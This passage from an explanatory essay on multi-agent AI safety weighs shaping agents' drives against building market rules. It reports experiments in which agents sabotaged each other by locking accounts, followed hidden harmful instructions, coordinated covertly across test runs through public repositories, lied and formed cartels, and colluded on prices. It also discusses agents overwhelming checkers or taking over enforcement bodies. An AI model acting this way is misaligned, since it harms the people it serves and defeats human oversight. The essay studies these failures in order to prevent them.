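In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents conflicting orders to translate the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model, agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging the others' work, for example by locking their accounts. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. With two older models, most runs ended by force or never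 settled. These results are useful warnings about particular failures, but Anthropic did not test whether a whole society met targets set in advance.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) examines what breaks when many agents interact. The network had more than 100 agents, according to Crawley and Tanaka. In an earlier simulated marketplace, Microsoft Research found that smaller models often followed harmful instructions hidden in the text they read, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did.

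The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. According to Anderson, this happened during cybersecurity testing, so the institute, like OpenAI, discovered group behaviour while testing for something else.

The largest published tests also involve far fewer agents than actual use. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published data on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16. Cost is one obstacle to larger tests. Hammond and colleagues write that agents from different companies will meet after release, so the companies may need to test them together, but commercial secrecy discourages this. They suggest that governments could help through AI safety institutes.

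### Better drives or better rules

Designers with limited money must divide it between the agents' drives and the rules around them. Byrnes concentrates on drives. Tomašev and colleagues start with rules, because they think people can regulate visible transactions more easily than a mind they cannot read. They propose markets in which every agent has a verified owner, a reputation and a deposit that it loses if it behaves maliciously. Agents would also pay for harm they cause others. An agent that filled a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, for example, would pay a higher fee because it made searching harder for everyone.

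Hammond and colleagues agree that good agents are not enough, because even capable agents that each serve their owner faithfully and have very similar goals can produce a disaster together. Tennenholtz and Madmon would likewise move the emphasis from optimising agents to governing the systems they form.

Trying to correct an agent's disposition can also replace one problem with another. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to do business, it lied, formed illegal cartels and refused refunds in Vending-Bench Arena. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic sees a similar problem with trust, since an agent that is harder to fool may also ignore a lone colleague who is right. Human societies handle this partly through courts, reputations and peer review, which do not require anyone to become a better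 judge of character.

But rules work poorly if agents want to get around them. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings, so the transparency that helps a regulator monitor prices also helped the agents collude. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that agents could overwhelm human checkers, and that powerful people or the agents themselves could take over the body that enforces the rules.

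Neither side relies on a single remedy. Tomašev and colleagues keep the alignment of individual agents as a second layer of defence, and Hammond and colleagues recommend research on both cooperative dispositions and institutions. They differ from Byrnes mainly over which layer must work if the other fails. Rules have an advantage for agents that people can still monitor and stop, because designers can change a fee after release more easily than a motive. Drives matter more as agents become able to evade or control their overseers, the case that worries Byrnes.

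For a small society, designers can directly compare changing the rules with changing the drives. In the orchard, they could keep envy and guilt fixed and change the fine so that the 50 points go to the other agents instead of disappearing. They could then restore the original fine and change the drives. If the redistributed fine meets all the targets across several strengths of envy, the designers have less reason to search for the perfect drive. If the society works only within a narrow range of drive settings, whichever rule they try, better rules are unlikely to make it safe.
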